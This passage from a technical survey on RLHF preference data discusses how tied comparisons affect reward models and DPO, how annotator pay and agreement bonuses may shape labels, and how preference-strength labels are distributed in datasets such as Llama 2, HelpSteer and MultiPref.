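Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, prove that a reward model trained on forced choices can underestimate the strength of preferences, even with unlimited data. They assume that people's real judgements follow the Rao–Kupper model, and that annotators who see a tie but must choose a winner pick one at random.

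The table above shows why. At a true gap of 1, A wins 47.5% of the time outright and gets half of the 41.5% that would have been ties, for a total of 68.3%. A Bradley–Terry model fits that share with a gap of 0.77. Liu and colleagues show that every gap shrinks towards zero in this way, by at most log[(1 + θ²) / 2θ], where θ is e^α. The limit is 0.51 in this example.

Ties that the developer discards have a different effect. At a true gap of 1 under Rao–Kupper, A wins 81% of the comparisons that remain, so the fitted gap rises to 1.47. The results change again if people's judgements follow Davidson's model:

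| Treatment of ties, true gap of 1 | Fitted gap if Rao–Kupper is right | Fitted gap if Davidson is right |
|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| Half a win each, a 0.5 label, or random forced choices | 0.77 | 0.50 |

Leaving out ties can therefore exaggerate preference strength, understate it or leave it unchanged, depending on how the developer leaves them out and which model describes the annotators.

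None of these errors changes the order of the responses, so they matter mainly for reinforcement learning. Even there, a developer can correct an error that shrinks all gaps by the same proportion. In the Davidson example, half-wins halve every gap, so halving β, the weight of the drift penalty, would restore the balance between reward and penalty. The error in the Rao–Kupper example is harder to correct because it shrinks a gap of 1 by 23% but a gap of 3 by 15%.

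The proof also depends heavily on the assumption that people settle ties at random. In Rao and Kupper's account, a judge who declares a tie still perceives a difference, but one below the threshold. If judges who are forced to choose follow that faint impression, A wins whenever the perceived difference is above zero. This happens with probability σ(d), exactly as in the Bradley–Terry model, so the fitted gap is correct. Forced choice would then recover information that a tie button discards, much as NVIDIA hoped. Annotators probably settle some ties at random and others by faint impression. A developer could test this by letting people declare ties, then making them choose a winner for the tied pairs and checking how often independent annotators agree.

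### Experiments with ties in training

Liu et al. and Chen et al. mainly tested their methods with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO scores a response as β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], where π is the language model being trained and π₀ is the model before training, and puts the difference between the two responses' scores into the usual Bradley–Terry loss. A positive score means that training has made the response more likely.

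Liu and colleagues first ran a simulation with known true scores. They generated choices from the Rao–Kupper model and trained one network on data with ties and another on the same data with random winners in place of ties. The network trained with ties had a smaller average error in its score gaps, by 0.021 when pairs with equal scores had a one-third chance of tying and by 0.035 when they had an 82% chance. This confirms the direction of the proof, but the simulated data satisfied all of the proof's assumptions.

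Next they adjusted the DPO loss for the bias that their formula predicts and trained on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, which has no ties. With a very small language model (160 million parameters), accuracy on test pairs rose from 53.3% to 60.4% at the best of three settings. A larger model trained with that setting beat ordinary DPO in 55.8% of decided comparisons with Llama 3 as judge and 53.7% with Qwen2. The accuracy gain is large, but the baseline was barely better than chance, and the researchers chose that setting by its test accuracy. Since nobody knows the true gaps in Anthropic's data, the experiment can't show that the adjustment worked by correcting them.

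The last experiment used simulated ties, found by having two language models judge whether the responses in each of Anthropic's pairs were equally good. Llama 3 found 847 ties and Qwen2 found 3,553, out of more than 160,000 pairs. Because so few ties would have had little effect in the full dataset, Liu and colleagues built smaller training sets with different shares of tied pairs. They compared ordinary DPO, which used the original winners, with a version that used the Rao–Kupper loss for ties. The tie version did better as the share of ties rose, and its lead was clearest when every pair was a tie.

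That last comparison is a weak test of whether ties are useful. When every pair is a tie, ordinary DPO learns only from winners that may be nearly arbitrary, while the tie version learns to keep the two scores equal, which leaves the language model largely unchanged. The result shows that learning from doubtful winners can be worse than learning very little, but not that adding ties to a normal dataset is better than discarding them.

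Chen and colleagues compared these options more directly, though their ties were also artificial. For translation, they generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The best and worst translations made a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores made a tied pair. For summaries of Reddit posts, they trained a model with DPO on all the human comparisons and then treated the pair with the smallest score gap for each post as a tie. These ties made up 15.3% of the pairs.

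Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the marginally better response as the winner, lowered quality. With the Rao–Kupper or Davidson loss, adding them kept quality level with DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and the model drifted less from its starting point. The drift was smaller because DPO scores a response by how much training changes its probability relative to the starting model. Two tied responses should have equal scores, so training on them favours keeping the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the starting model.

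The ties also made score gaps more informative. On new translation pairs, Chen and colleagues used the gaps to decide whether each pair was clear or tied:

| Training (β = 0.1, Rao–Kupper rule) | Clear pairs identified | Tied pairs identified | Standard deviation of gaps on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 13.2 |
| DPO, tied pairs added as wins | 72.0% | 62.1% | 4.8 |
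| Rao–Kupper loss, clear and tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% | 1.3 |

The model trained only on clear pairs gave most tied pairs a near-certain winner. Discarding ties carries this risk because it leaves no examples of small gaps in the training data. Adding ties also shrank the gaps on clear pairs, from an average of 8.2 to 2.9 with the Rao–Kupper loss, so part of the change in spread is a change of scale. The improvement in identifying ties is the more convincing result.

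Chen and colleagues therefore give a good reason not to treat ties as wins, and some reason to keep them. But the best quality they reached with ties was about the same as without them, and their main comparison leaves out the simplest way to keep a tie, which is to label it 0.5. Their ties also came from an automatic measure or a model's own scores, so the pairs had small gaps by construction. Liu and colleagues cite the lack of human data with ties and the cost of collecting it, but WebGPT's comparisons and MultiPref both include human ties, and either would allow a more realistic test.

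### What a tie depends on

The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models both assume that only the score gap affects the chance of a tie. Ameli and colleagues tested this on 1,374,996 Chatbot Arena votes between 129 chatbots, of which 20.4% were ties. Each chatbot had a single score for all its answers. With one parameter for how common ties are, both models missed the observed tie results by more than 10%. When the researchers let this parameter vary between pairs of chatbots, the error fell by two orders of magnitude. The extra parameters would improve the fit in any case, but the size of the improvement suggests that some pairs tie for reasons other than having similar scores. The change mattered little at the top of the leaderboard, where the ranking was stable under every model they compared.

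The question itself may be one such reason. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three sets of Arena votes (text, search and image tasks) in which 30–40% of votes were draws. They had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 questions from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely on questions rated 0 for difficulty and 35% more likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. The difference between the two chatbots' leaderboard ratings hardly mattered, and draws became slightly less likely only in the 10% of votes where it was widest.

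They then tested whether draws help to rank chatbots. Four rating systems predicted each vote from the votes before it, then updated their ratings. Skipping the update after a draw improved the predictions by a relative 0.5% to 3%, even though the systems still had to predict draws. Skipping the same number of updates at random made no difference, so the gain did not come from using less data.

Counting a tie as half a win for each side can mislead on a chatbot leaderboard, but this problem doesn't carry over to reward models. A strong chatbot and a weak one can both name the capital of France. The question is too easy to separate them, so giving each half a win wrongly pulls their overall ratings together. A reward model scores the answers instead of the chatbots, and two correct one-line answers should have nearly the same score. Tang and colleagues' finding fits the view that ties often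 mark responses that really are equal.

Similar training can also produce similar answers. *DR-Arena* (2026) describes an automated contest in which systems research a question and write a report, with harder follow-up tasks to separate closely matched systems. Two OpenAI systems needed unusually many rounds, and the paper suggests that they tied more often because they shared data and habits of reasoning. Unlike Tang and colleagues, it finds some link with overall skill, since pairs closer in skill needed more rounds on average (correlation between rounds and skill gap −0.61, p = 0.045), but the evidence for this link is weak.

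*RewardBench 2* (2025), a test set for reward models, covers ties without using human tie labels. Prompts in its Ties section have several correct answers, which a good reward model should score about equally. The test has two parts: every correct answer should score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be wider than the spread among the correct answers. For example, if the prompt is to name a prime number below 10, a model does well on both parts if it gives 2, 5 and 7 scores of 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, and gives 9 a score of −1. If the primes instead scored 3.0, 2.9 and 1.0, and 9 scored 0.5, the order would still be right, but the model would fail the second part. In reinforcement learning, a language model would then gain more reward by switching from 7 to 2, both correct, than by switching from 9 to 7.

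An ordinary accuracy test would not detect this fault, because it checks only which response scores higher. Yet researchers often leave out the Ties section. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) excludes it because it doesn't fit the paper's evaluation method, which leaves 1,763 cases. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) counts 1,865 samples in the full benchmark, across six categories, so the Ties section has about 100. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) also excludes the section, and it counts a tie for the top score as an error in the remaining sections, where each prompt has exactly one correct response.

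## What annotators are paid and how pay may affect labels

Judging how much better one long response is than another takes time, and how annotators are paid affects whether they can take that time without losing income. Researchers who release preference data usually describe the scale and instructions in detail but disclose much less about pay.

### What dataset papers disclose

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), researchers paid participants £9 an hour in November and December 2023 to fill in a survey, talk to language models and rate the replies. They recruited the participants through Prolific, a site that supplies people for studies.

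OpenAI's summarisation project paid annotators by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they completed. Nakano and colleagues also paid WebGPT's 56 contractors by the hour, and the five busiest supplied about half the data. Bai and colleagues instead paid per task on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and aimed for earnings well above California's minimum wage.

The data collection appendix of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports whether annotators thought their pay was fair but not how much they earned. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 17 agreed that it was fair and two were neutral. The largest groups by nationality were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each), followed by American (17%). Since living costs differ so much between these countries, "fair" could describe very different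 wages.

According to Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA, the vendor Scale AI set pay for HelpSteer2-Preference by project, skill and local cost of living, and showed workers the rate on its platform. This policy implies that specialists earn more than general annotators, but doesn't specify how much more. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues report that a second vendor, Translated, ensured that active annotators earned at least their local minimum wage.

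| Project | Year | Where workers came from | Pay as described |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | 2020 | Upwork, Scale AI, Lionbridge | Hourly |
| WebGPT | 2021 | Upwork, Surge AI | Hourly |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | Upwork, Scale AI | 17 of 19 respondents called it fair |
| Anthropic helpful and harmless | 2022 | Mechanical Turk | Per task, aiming well above California's minimum wage |
| PRISM | 2023 | Prolific | £9 an hour |
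| HelpSteer2-Preference | 2024 | Scale AI | Depends on project, skill and region |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | Scale AI, Translated | At least local minimum wage (Translated) |

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) reports that the vendor Surge AI paid at least $20 an hour for active work in 2022. Participants in that study answered test questions, some with a model's help, so the figure doesn't show what Surge AI paid people to compare responses.

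### Buying labels through a vendor

Many developers buy preference data from a company that recruits and manages the annotators. According to Lambert, the developer and the vendor sign a contract and agree on detailed instructions, and the vendor then delivers the data in weekly batches. In the first weeks, the two sides refine the task, and the developer discards a larger share of the data than it does later. By the fourth or fifth week, the developer hopes to see the data improving its model. Lambert's example of a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks.

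Other terms in these contracts affect what outsiders can study. Developers have to book annotators weeks ahead for high-demand subjects such as mathematics and coding, and the default terms often prohibit developers from publishing what they make with the data.

Estimates for large projects are much less certain. *Llama 2*, an Interconnects newsletter post on the release of Meta's model, used market rates to estimate the cost of the model's preference data. Even after a correction, the post gives two figures, about $25 million and more than $8 million. Divided by Meta's million or more comparisons, that is somewhere between a few dollars and $25 per comparison.

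Annotators' wages cannbe calculated from these prices alone. Suppose a vendor charges $12 for each finished pair, has three people judge every pair and discards one pair in ten. It then needs 3.33 judgements per finished pair, so it receives $3.60 per judgement. If a judgement takes ten minutes, the vendor receives $21.60 an hour, which has to cover recruitment, checking, software and profit as well as the annotator's pay. If a judgement takes 20 minutes, the vendor receives only $10.80 an hour at the same contract price.

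A developer who buys finished pairs may also not know how the vendor rewards its annotators. Two datasets with the same scale and instructions could come from annotators with different incentives to hurry, agree with one another or avoid strong labels.

### Pay per task

Pay per task rewards speed. If a comparison pays 50 cents, an annotator who reads carefully for five minutes earns $6 an hour, while one who skims for two minutes earns $15. Shah and Zhou (2014) add in *Double or Nothing* that workers paid per task will also answer questions they are unsure about, because skipping a question costs them money.

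The effect of haste on strength labels is hard to predict. An annotator who skims may miss a serious factual error and mark the better response only "slightly better", or may be impressed by neat formatting and choose "much better" for a response with no other advantage. An annotator who has stopped reading may click the same button every time, which would skew the labels, although skew has other causes too.

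Hourly pay removes the direct reward for rushing, but employers can still pressure annotators to work quickly. On its summarisation project, OpenAI kept only annotators who met minimum standards for both speed and agreement with the researchers, and dismissed the lowest performers. Slow readers could therefore have lost their jobs, even though spending longer on a comparison would not have reduced their pay.

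### Rewards for agreement

Developers often judge annotators by how well their labels agree with other people's. For InstructGPT, OpenAI screened candidates partly on agreement with researchers' labels, with a flexible cutoff of 75%. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Scale AI first built a set of benchmark questions on which several trusted annotators agreed. The project discarded data from workers who did poorly on the quality checks.

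These checks decide who gets work, so annotators already have an incentive to agree. A cash bonus for agreement would strengthen it. Suppose an annotator thinks a response is much better, but expects 60% of colleagues to choose "slightly better", 30% "better" and 10% "much better". If the bonus requires an exact match with one randomly chosen colleague, the annotator expects a 10% chance of earning it with the honest label and a 60% chance with "slightly better". If the bonus allows a difference of one level, the annotator can expect to earn it every time by choosing "better", because all three labels are within one level of it.

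Each bonus would concentrate the labels on a different level. Both would also raise agreement between annotators, which is the usual measure of label quality, while making the labels less informative about individual preferences.

Many checks avoid this problem by using only the annotator's choice of response, but they then give annotators no incentive to label strength carefully. OpenAI's summarisation project calculated annotators' agreement with researchers without using the confidence ratings, so giving every choice the same confidence would not have lowered an annotator's score on that measure. The project did use confidence ratings elsewhere.

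Checking a graded answer is also harder than checking a choice. In the 2019 project, researchers first asked annotators for ratings from 1 to 10, which can carry more information per label. They dropped the ratings because they found it difficult to gauge how well annotators were doing.

### A payment rule that rewards honest confidence

Shah and Zhou designed a payment rule under which workers earn the most, on average, by reporting their true confidence. The employer hides some questions with known answers among the rest. Workers start with a small bonus, and each hidden question multiplies it by a factor that depends on their stated confidence and whether they answered correctly.

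The employer first decides what each confidence level should mean. Suppose workers should choose "absolutely sure" when they are more than 75% confident and "moderately sure" when they are between 50% and 75% confident. Suppose also that "absolutely sure" should pay better than skipping only when confidence exceeds two-thirds. Shah and Zhou's formula then gives these factors:

| Stated confidence | If right | If wrong |
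|---|---|---|
| Absolutely sure | 1.5 | 0 |
| Moderately sure | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Skip the question | 1 | 1 |

A worker who is 60% confident can expect a factor of 0.6 × 1.25 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.05 from "moderately sure" but only 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.90 from "absolutely sure". The comparison reverses as confidence rises:

| True confidence | Average factor for "moderately sure" | Average factor for "absolutely sure" |
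|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| 90% | 1.20 | 1.35 |

With three hidden questions and a starting bonus of 80 cents, an annotator who answers all three correctly and marks each "absolutely sure" earns $2.70. An annotator with one right answer marked "absolutely sure", one right answer marked "moderately sure" and one wrong answer marked "moderately sure" earns 80 × 1.5 × 1.25 × 0.75 cents, or about $1.13. Any wrong answer marked "absolutely sure" reduces the bonus to zero.

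Multiplying the factors makes random guessing unprofitable. In a simpler version of the rule, workers can only answer or skip. Each right answer to a hidden question doubles the bonus, and a wrong one reduces it to zero. With three two-option questions and a maximum of 80 cents, someone who guesses every answer earns 10 cents on average. They would average 40 cents under a rule that added a separate reward for each right answer. Shah and Zhou prove that, for given confidence cutoffs, their full rule is the only one that both gives workers an incentive to report their confidence honestly and pays the minimum to a worker who claims the highest confidence on every hidden question they attempt and gets them all wrong.

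The proof assumes that workers care only about their average earnings. Someone who dislikes risk will avoid "absolutely sure", because one mistake costs the whole bonus. For example, a worker who values money by its square root, so that four times the money is worth only twice as much, would need 89% confidence to choose "absolutely sure", instead of 75%. The rule would then produce too few strong labels. Shah and Zhou argue that the assumption is reasonable for people who do many small tasks, and they extend the rule to workers with other attitudes to risk.

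Shah and Zhou tested the payment rule on Mechanical Turk with nine tasks, such as recognising a landmark, and 945 completed assignments. Workers paid under the rule made fewer errors on the questions they attempted than workers paid a fixed amount per correct answer, and answers with higher stated confidence were more often correct. Total pay was similar or lower. However, the comparison group couldn't skip questions or state confidence, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the payment rule from the effect of having those options. Shah and Zhou call the tests preliminary and doubt that workers fully understood the rule after such brief exposure.

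This rule would be harder to apply to preference data, because many pairs have no known right answer. The developer could treat the choice most other annotators made as the right answer. Annotators would then earn the most by choosing the response they expect the majority to prefer and reporting how likely they think that is. That estimate might make a useful soft label, but annotators with unusual tastes would have to hide them to maximize their pay.

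The rule also rewards annotators only for reporting their confidence honestly, so an annotator comparing the two recipes described earlier would do best to answer "absolutely sure". To reward an honest "much better", the developer would need an independent measure of how much better the response is.

### Incentives tested on preference annotators

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts quality checks and bonuses to preference data. It models an annotator who judges some pairs carefully and picks at random on the rest, and better incentives raise the careful share. Under this model, random picks would shrink the score gaps that a Bradley–Terry model fits, and large gaps would shrink proportionally more. If annotators are careful 80% of the time, a response whose true score is 1 higher than the other's wins 68% of the time instead of 73%, and the fitted gap is about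 0.78. A true gap of 3 shrinks to about 1.83.

The paper compares two kinds of contract. One pays a fixed bonus to annotators who pass a quality check, and the other raises pay in proportion to measured quality. Under a pass mark, annotators can reduce their effort until they only just pass, and a more accurate check lets them aim closer to the mark. The paper proves that more checking brings either contract closer to the best possible result, but the proportional contract improves faster. Going from 25 checked answers to 100 cuts the remaining shortfall by a factor of about 4 under proportional pay and about 2.4 under a pass mark, if the asymptotic rates hold at those numbers. The analysis covers only labels that record which response the annotator preferred, and leaves graded labels to future work.

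Both contracts require a way to measure how carefully annotators work. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, compared two kinds of hidden check with 90 annotators on Prolific. One was an ordinary preference pair with a clear answer, and the other contained an explicit instruction such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who passed every check were compared with those who failed at least one on their accuracy on the remaining pairs. The gap was larger when the checks were ordinary pairs, so those checks were better at identifying careful workers.

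The researchers interpret the larger difference as a sign that ordinary pairs influenced behaviour more. But better detection would produce the same difference even if nobody worked harder. The payment rule was the same for both groups, so the experiment doesn't show how a bonus affects effort.

The researchers' method of choosing golden pairs would also cause problems for a confidence bonus. They used an existing reward model to find pairs with a near-certain winner. In most of the six datasets they examined, the model's predictions matched human choices on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs where those predictions were most certain. But Shah and Zhou's proof assumes that the hidden questions are a random sample of all the questions. If only obvious pairs affect pay, an annotator gains nothing by accurately reporting doubt on difficult pairs, where the developer most needs honest weak labels.

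*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often answer without a settled opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question, especially when the question concerns values. This disputes the assumption in both 2025 papers that annotators have preferences and will report them if the incentives are right. When an annotator has no preference, a bonus for honesty can't recover one.

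In their analysis of two datasets, they also found that inconsistency leaned in particular directions, which challenges the assumption that unreliable answers are random. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Errors that lean one way can change which response wins as well as shrink the score gap. However, OpenAI's summarisation project found that leaving out workers with poorer agreement did not help its reward models. Judging summaries of Reddit posts involves fewer contested values than judging harm, which may explain part of the difference.

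None of these studies tested how pay affects strength labels. The experiments with preference annotators measured accuracy and consistency, while Shah and Zhou measured confidence on factual questions. So the effects of per-task pay and agreement bonuses on strength labels are still predictions, as is the benefit of paying for honest confidence.

MultiPref can't show whether pay affects labels either, although both experts and ordinary crowdworkers judged every pair. Even if the two groups earned different amounts, a difference in their labels could come from knowledge as easily as from pay. A direct test would assign similar annotators at random to different payment schemes and give them the same pairs. To tell whether a scheme improved the labels or only changed them, the test would also have to check whether strong labels predicted the choices of a separate group whose pay didn't depend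 on agreement.

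## How strength labels are distributed in real datasets

Published counts of strength labels show no common pattern. Meta's annotators gave weaker labels as its chatbots improved. In three of the four subsets of NVIDIA's 2025 dataset, the most common label was a plain "better". The causes are hard to separate because the counts depend on the responses being compared, the annotators' habits and how their answers are combined.

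### Llama 2's labels weakened over time

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in the *Llama 2* paper that the share of "negligibly better / unsure" labels rose sharply over Meta's 14 weekly batches of comparisons, while the share of "significantly better" labels fell. Meta used the incoming data to train better chatbots and had them write the responses for later batches. The paper attributes the trend to this cycle, since annotators find it hard to choose between two equally good responses.

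The batches also grew, from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last. The last seven hold 80% of all 1,418,091 comparisons, so the label mix in the pooled dataset is much closer to that of the later batches than to that of the early ones.

Meta's explanation is plausible, but the trend alone can't confirm it because other things changed over the same period. Meta brought in more annotators, who may have used the scale differently, and existing annotators gained practice. Annotators began with simple prompts and moved on to harder ones. The average response also grew from 159 to 259 tokens (words or pieces of words), and when two responses are long, the faults in one can offset the faults in the other.

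### How averaging shapes HelpSteer2-Preference

Each label in HelpSteer2-Preference is the rounded mean of the three closest annotator ratings for a pair. Of every 100 pairs, NVIDIA dropped about 10 because those ratings were too far apart and about 20 more (22% of the remaining 90) because they averaged to zero. The reported agreement of 0.878 therefore covers only the roughly 70 pairs that remained.

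Wang and colleagues report that the labels peak at zero and become rarer towards both ends of the scale. "Slightly better" accounts for 33.3% of pairs, 18.5% in favour of the second response and 14.8% in favour of the first. Another 21.9% are labelled zero, which leaves 44.8% for "better" and "much better". The split between these two grades can be calculated from the labels' mean (0.065) and standard deviation (1.72). The mean squared label is 1.72² + 0.065², or about 2.96, and "slightly better" contributes 0.333 of that. If b is the share of "better" (±2) and m the share of "much better" (±3), then 4b + 9m = 2.63 and b + m = 0.448, so b is about 28% and m about 17%.

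| Averaged label | Share of all pairs | Share of pairs kept for training |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 22% | Excluded |
| Slightly better | 33% | 43% |
| Better | 28% | 36% |
| Much better | 17% | 21% |

"Slightly better" is the most common grade in the training data, and more than half of the training pairs have a stronger label. The peak at zero in a chart of these labels is misleading because the chart has one bar for zero but two for every other grade, one for each response that could be preferred.

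Averaging also moves labels towards the middle grade. Suppose three annotators all prefer the same response, and each is equally likely to call it "slightly better", "better" or "much better". Of the 27 possible sets of answers, 19 have an average that rounds to "better", and only four round to each of the other grades. "Better" would therefore make up 70% of the averaged labels, although each annotator chose it only a third of the time.

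Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of comparisons and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written the second response more often, or that annotators remembered it better because they read it last. "Slightly better" labels account for 3.7 of the 5.1 percentage points of difference. Stronger models would probably have won more of the firm preferences too, so this fits the reading-order explanation somewhat better.

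### HelpSteer3-Preference and MultiPref

Wang and colleagues averaged labels the same way for HelpSteer3-Preference, but the shape of the distribution differed by subset. Labels in the General, STEM and Code subsets have two peaks, one near "better" for each response. Labels in the Multilingual subset have a single peak near zero, as in HelpSteer2-Preference. Because the mean is close to zero in every subset, the standard deviation roughly measures the typical strength.

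| Data | Vendor | Source of prompts | Shape | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Scale AI | WildChat-1M | Two peaks | 2.04 |
| STEM | Scale AI | WildChat-1M | Two peaks | 2.06 |
| Code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Two peaks | 1.92 |
| Multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | One peak | 1.70 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | ShareGPT | One peak | 1.72 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its annotators, deliberately or not, to give strong judgements, while Translated's annotators hedge more. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may be easier. Those prompts come from ShareGPT, a collection of users' ChatGPT conversations from before April 2023. Users may have kept their requests simple because models were weaker then, and different models may answer simple requests about equally well.

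Neither explanation is enough by itself. Scale AI's annotators also labelled HelpSteer2-Preference, which has one peak. The Code subset has two peaks even though its prompts also came from ShareGPT. Llama 2 also fits the second explanation poorly, since its labels became weaker as its prompts became harder. The subject matter, changes to the guidelines or the choice of models could also affect the distribution. To measure the effect of annotators' habits, a developer would need both vendors to label the same pairs.

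The Multilingual subset also has the lowest agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.857 against 0.896 for General, but its narrower spread of labels could explain the gap even if its annotators disagreed no more. Weighted kappa compares the disagreement between annotators with the disagreement expected by chance, which is larger when labels are more spread out. If the squared difference between two annotators' answers averaged 0.8 in both subsets, the average expected by chance would be twice the variance, or 8.0 for a standard deviation of 2.0 and 5.8 for one of 1.7. Kappa would then be 0.90 for the wider spread and 0.86 for the narrower one, close to the reported values.

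Kaufmann and colleagues found that 26.3% of MultiPref's individual answers, before averaging, were ties, after they removed pairs with very long texts. "Slight" preferences outnumbered "clear" ones. The gap can be roughly estimated from their training method, which matched slight preferences with clear ones from the same annotator and left 33.1% of the comparisons unmatched. If all of these were slight, "slight" would make up 67% of the answers that named a winner, and any clear ones among them would lower the figure. "Slight" therefore accounts for roughly 37–49% of all answers and "clear" for 25–37%.

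### Why weak labels are common

Even perfectly consistent annotators will give mostly weak labels if the paired responses are close in quality. Suppose the difference in quality between two responses follows a normal distribution centred on zero. Annotators call a difference below 0.5 "negligible", one from 0.5 to 1 "slight", one from 1 to 2 "better" and anything larger "significant". The label shares then depend on how widely the differences vary:

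| Standard deviation of the differences | Negligible | Slight | Better | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.7% | 18.6% | 30.0% | 31.7% |
| 1 | 38.3% | 30.0% | 27.2% | 4.6% |

Halving the standard deviation nearly doubles the share of the weakest label and cuts the share of the strongest by a factor of seven. Using better models doesn't change these shares if their responses still vary as much from one to the next.

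Now suppose the responses don't change but annotators double their thresholds, calling a difference "significant" only above 4 and "negligible" below 1. The shares in the first row become exactly those in the second. Label counts therefore cannot show whether responses have become more alike or annotators now require a larger difference for the same label. Both could have happened during the Llama 2 project, as annotators got used to better responses.

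The counts also don't show whether skew harms a reward model. If the responses in most pairs really are close in quality, a developer who pushed annotators to spread their answers evenly would make the labels less accurate.

Developers influence how much two responses differ by choosing which ones to pair. Meta paired responses from different versions of its chatbot and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, to make them more diverse. For HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA paired responses from different models in a pool of 17, including ones with 2 billion and 340 billion parameters. Pairs from models of such different sizes will probably get strong labels more often than pairs from the same model.

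Votes on Chatbot Arena support the link between closeness and weak preferences. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decisive votes. The median tie rate was 11.4% overall but 21.1% among closely matched chatbots, and the correlation between tie rate and winning margin was −0.575. Tang and colleagues found that the difference between two chatbots' ratings hardly affected whether a vote was a draw. The two results are compatible because Tang and colleagues studied single votes, which depend heavily on the question. Averaging hundreds of votes per pair removes much of that variation and makes a weaker effect of skill easier to see.

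Small differences are also common when language models do the rating. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined two such datasets, UltraFeedback with 61,000 pairs and an Argilla dataset with 7,000. In each dataset, about half of the pairs had ratings less than one point apart. This fits the view that many paired responses are similar, since human caution can't directly explain the result. However, language models may have their own rating habits.

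### Averages that hide opposite views

When annotators disagree about which response is better, the average of their answers may not match anyone's opinion. Answers of −3, −3, 3 and 3 average to zero, the same as four ties, even though every annotator had a strong preference. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for such splits in the individual annotations for MultiPref and HelpSteer2. For HelpSteer2, they inferred each annotator's preference from the separate helpfulness ratings and treated a difference of two or more points as a clear preference. They also included pairs that the public release leaves out because of high disagreement.

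In 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators on both sides had clear preferences. A label near zero would describe these pairs poorly, because it suggests that the choice hardly matters.

The spread limit in HelpSteer2-Preference removes many such pairs, but it can also produce a strong label that hides disagreement among annotators. Suppose five annotators answer −3, −3, 2, 2 and 2. The three closest answers are identical, so the final label is "better", which doesn't show that two of the five annotators thought the other response was much better.

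Zhang and colleagues argue that most of these splits come from differences in taste rather than mistakes. In the examples they classified, different preferences about the amount of detail contributed to 38% of MultiPref disagreements and 44% of HelpSteer2 disagreements. Unclear requests contributed to 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses to 14% and 24%. A disagreement could have several causes. The researchers who classified the examples agreed only moderately with each other (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58).

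They also found that reward models scored split pairs about as decisively as pairs on which annotators agreed, even when the models learned from every individual answer instead of the majority's choice. A large score gap is therefore not evidence that annotators agreed.

### Accuracy at each strength level

Reward models agree with annotators more often when the label is strong. Touvron and colleagues tested Meta's helpfulness and safety reward models on comparisons of the kind each was built for. The table shows how often each model gave the annotator's chosen response the higher score:

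| Reward model | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |

Overall accuracy depends on the mix of labels in the test set as well as on the model. Suppose the four strength levels, from strongest to weakest, make up 10%, 25%, 35% and 30% of the test pairs. The helpfulness model would then score 0.10 × 80.7 + 0.25 × 67.5 + 0.35 × 60.9 + 0.30 × 54.7, or about 63%. If the shares were 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, it would score about 70%. A second model that was two points more accurate at every level would score about 65% on the first mix, and so would look worse than the helpfulness model does on the second mix.

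In a project like Llama 2, where later batches contain more weak labels, accuracy on new data can fall even as the reward model improves. Developers can avoid this problem by comparing models on the same test pairs or by reporting accuracy for each strength level.

Meta's label mix can also be partly inferred from the overall accuracy figures. If all four levels had equal shares, accuracy would be 66.0% for helpfulness and 72.9% for safety. Both reported figures are lower, so the test pairs must have been skewed towards the weaker levels, especially for safety. At most about a third of the helpfulness pairs and a quarter of the safety pairs can have been labelled "significantly better", because a larger share would push accuracy above the reported figure even if every other pair were at the weakest level. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing, so the small early batches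 made up a larger share of the test data than of the training data. The training labels were therefore probably even weaker.

The low accuracy on weak labels could mean that the pairs are hard for the model or that the labels are unreliable, and accuracy alone is not enough to tell which. If every "negligibly better / unsure" label were correct, the helpfulness model would have picked the better response only 54.7% of the time. But if 44% of those labels were wrong, a model that picked the better response 90% of the time would match 0.9 × 0.56 + 0.1 × 0.44 of them, which is also about 55%.

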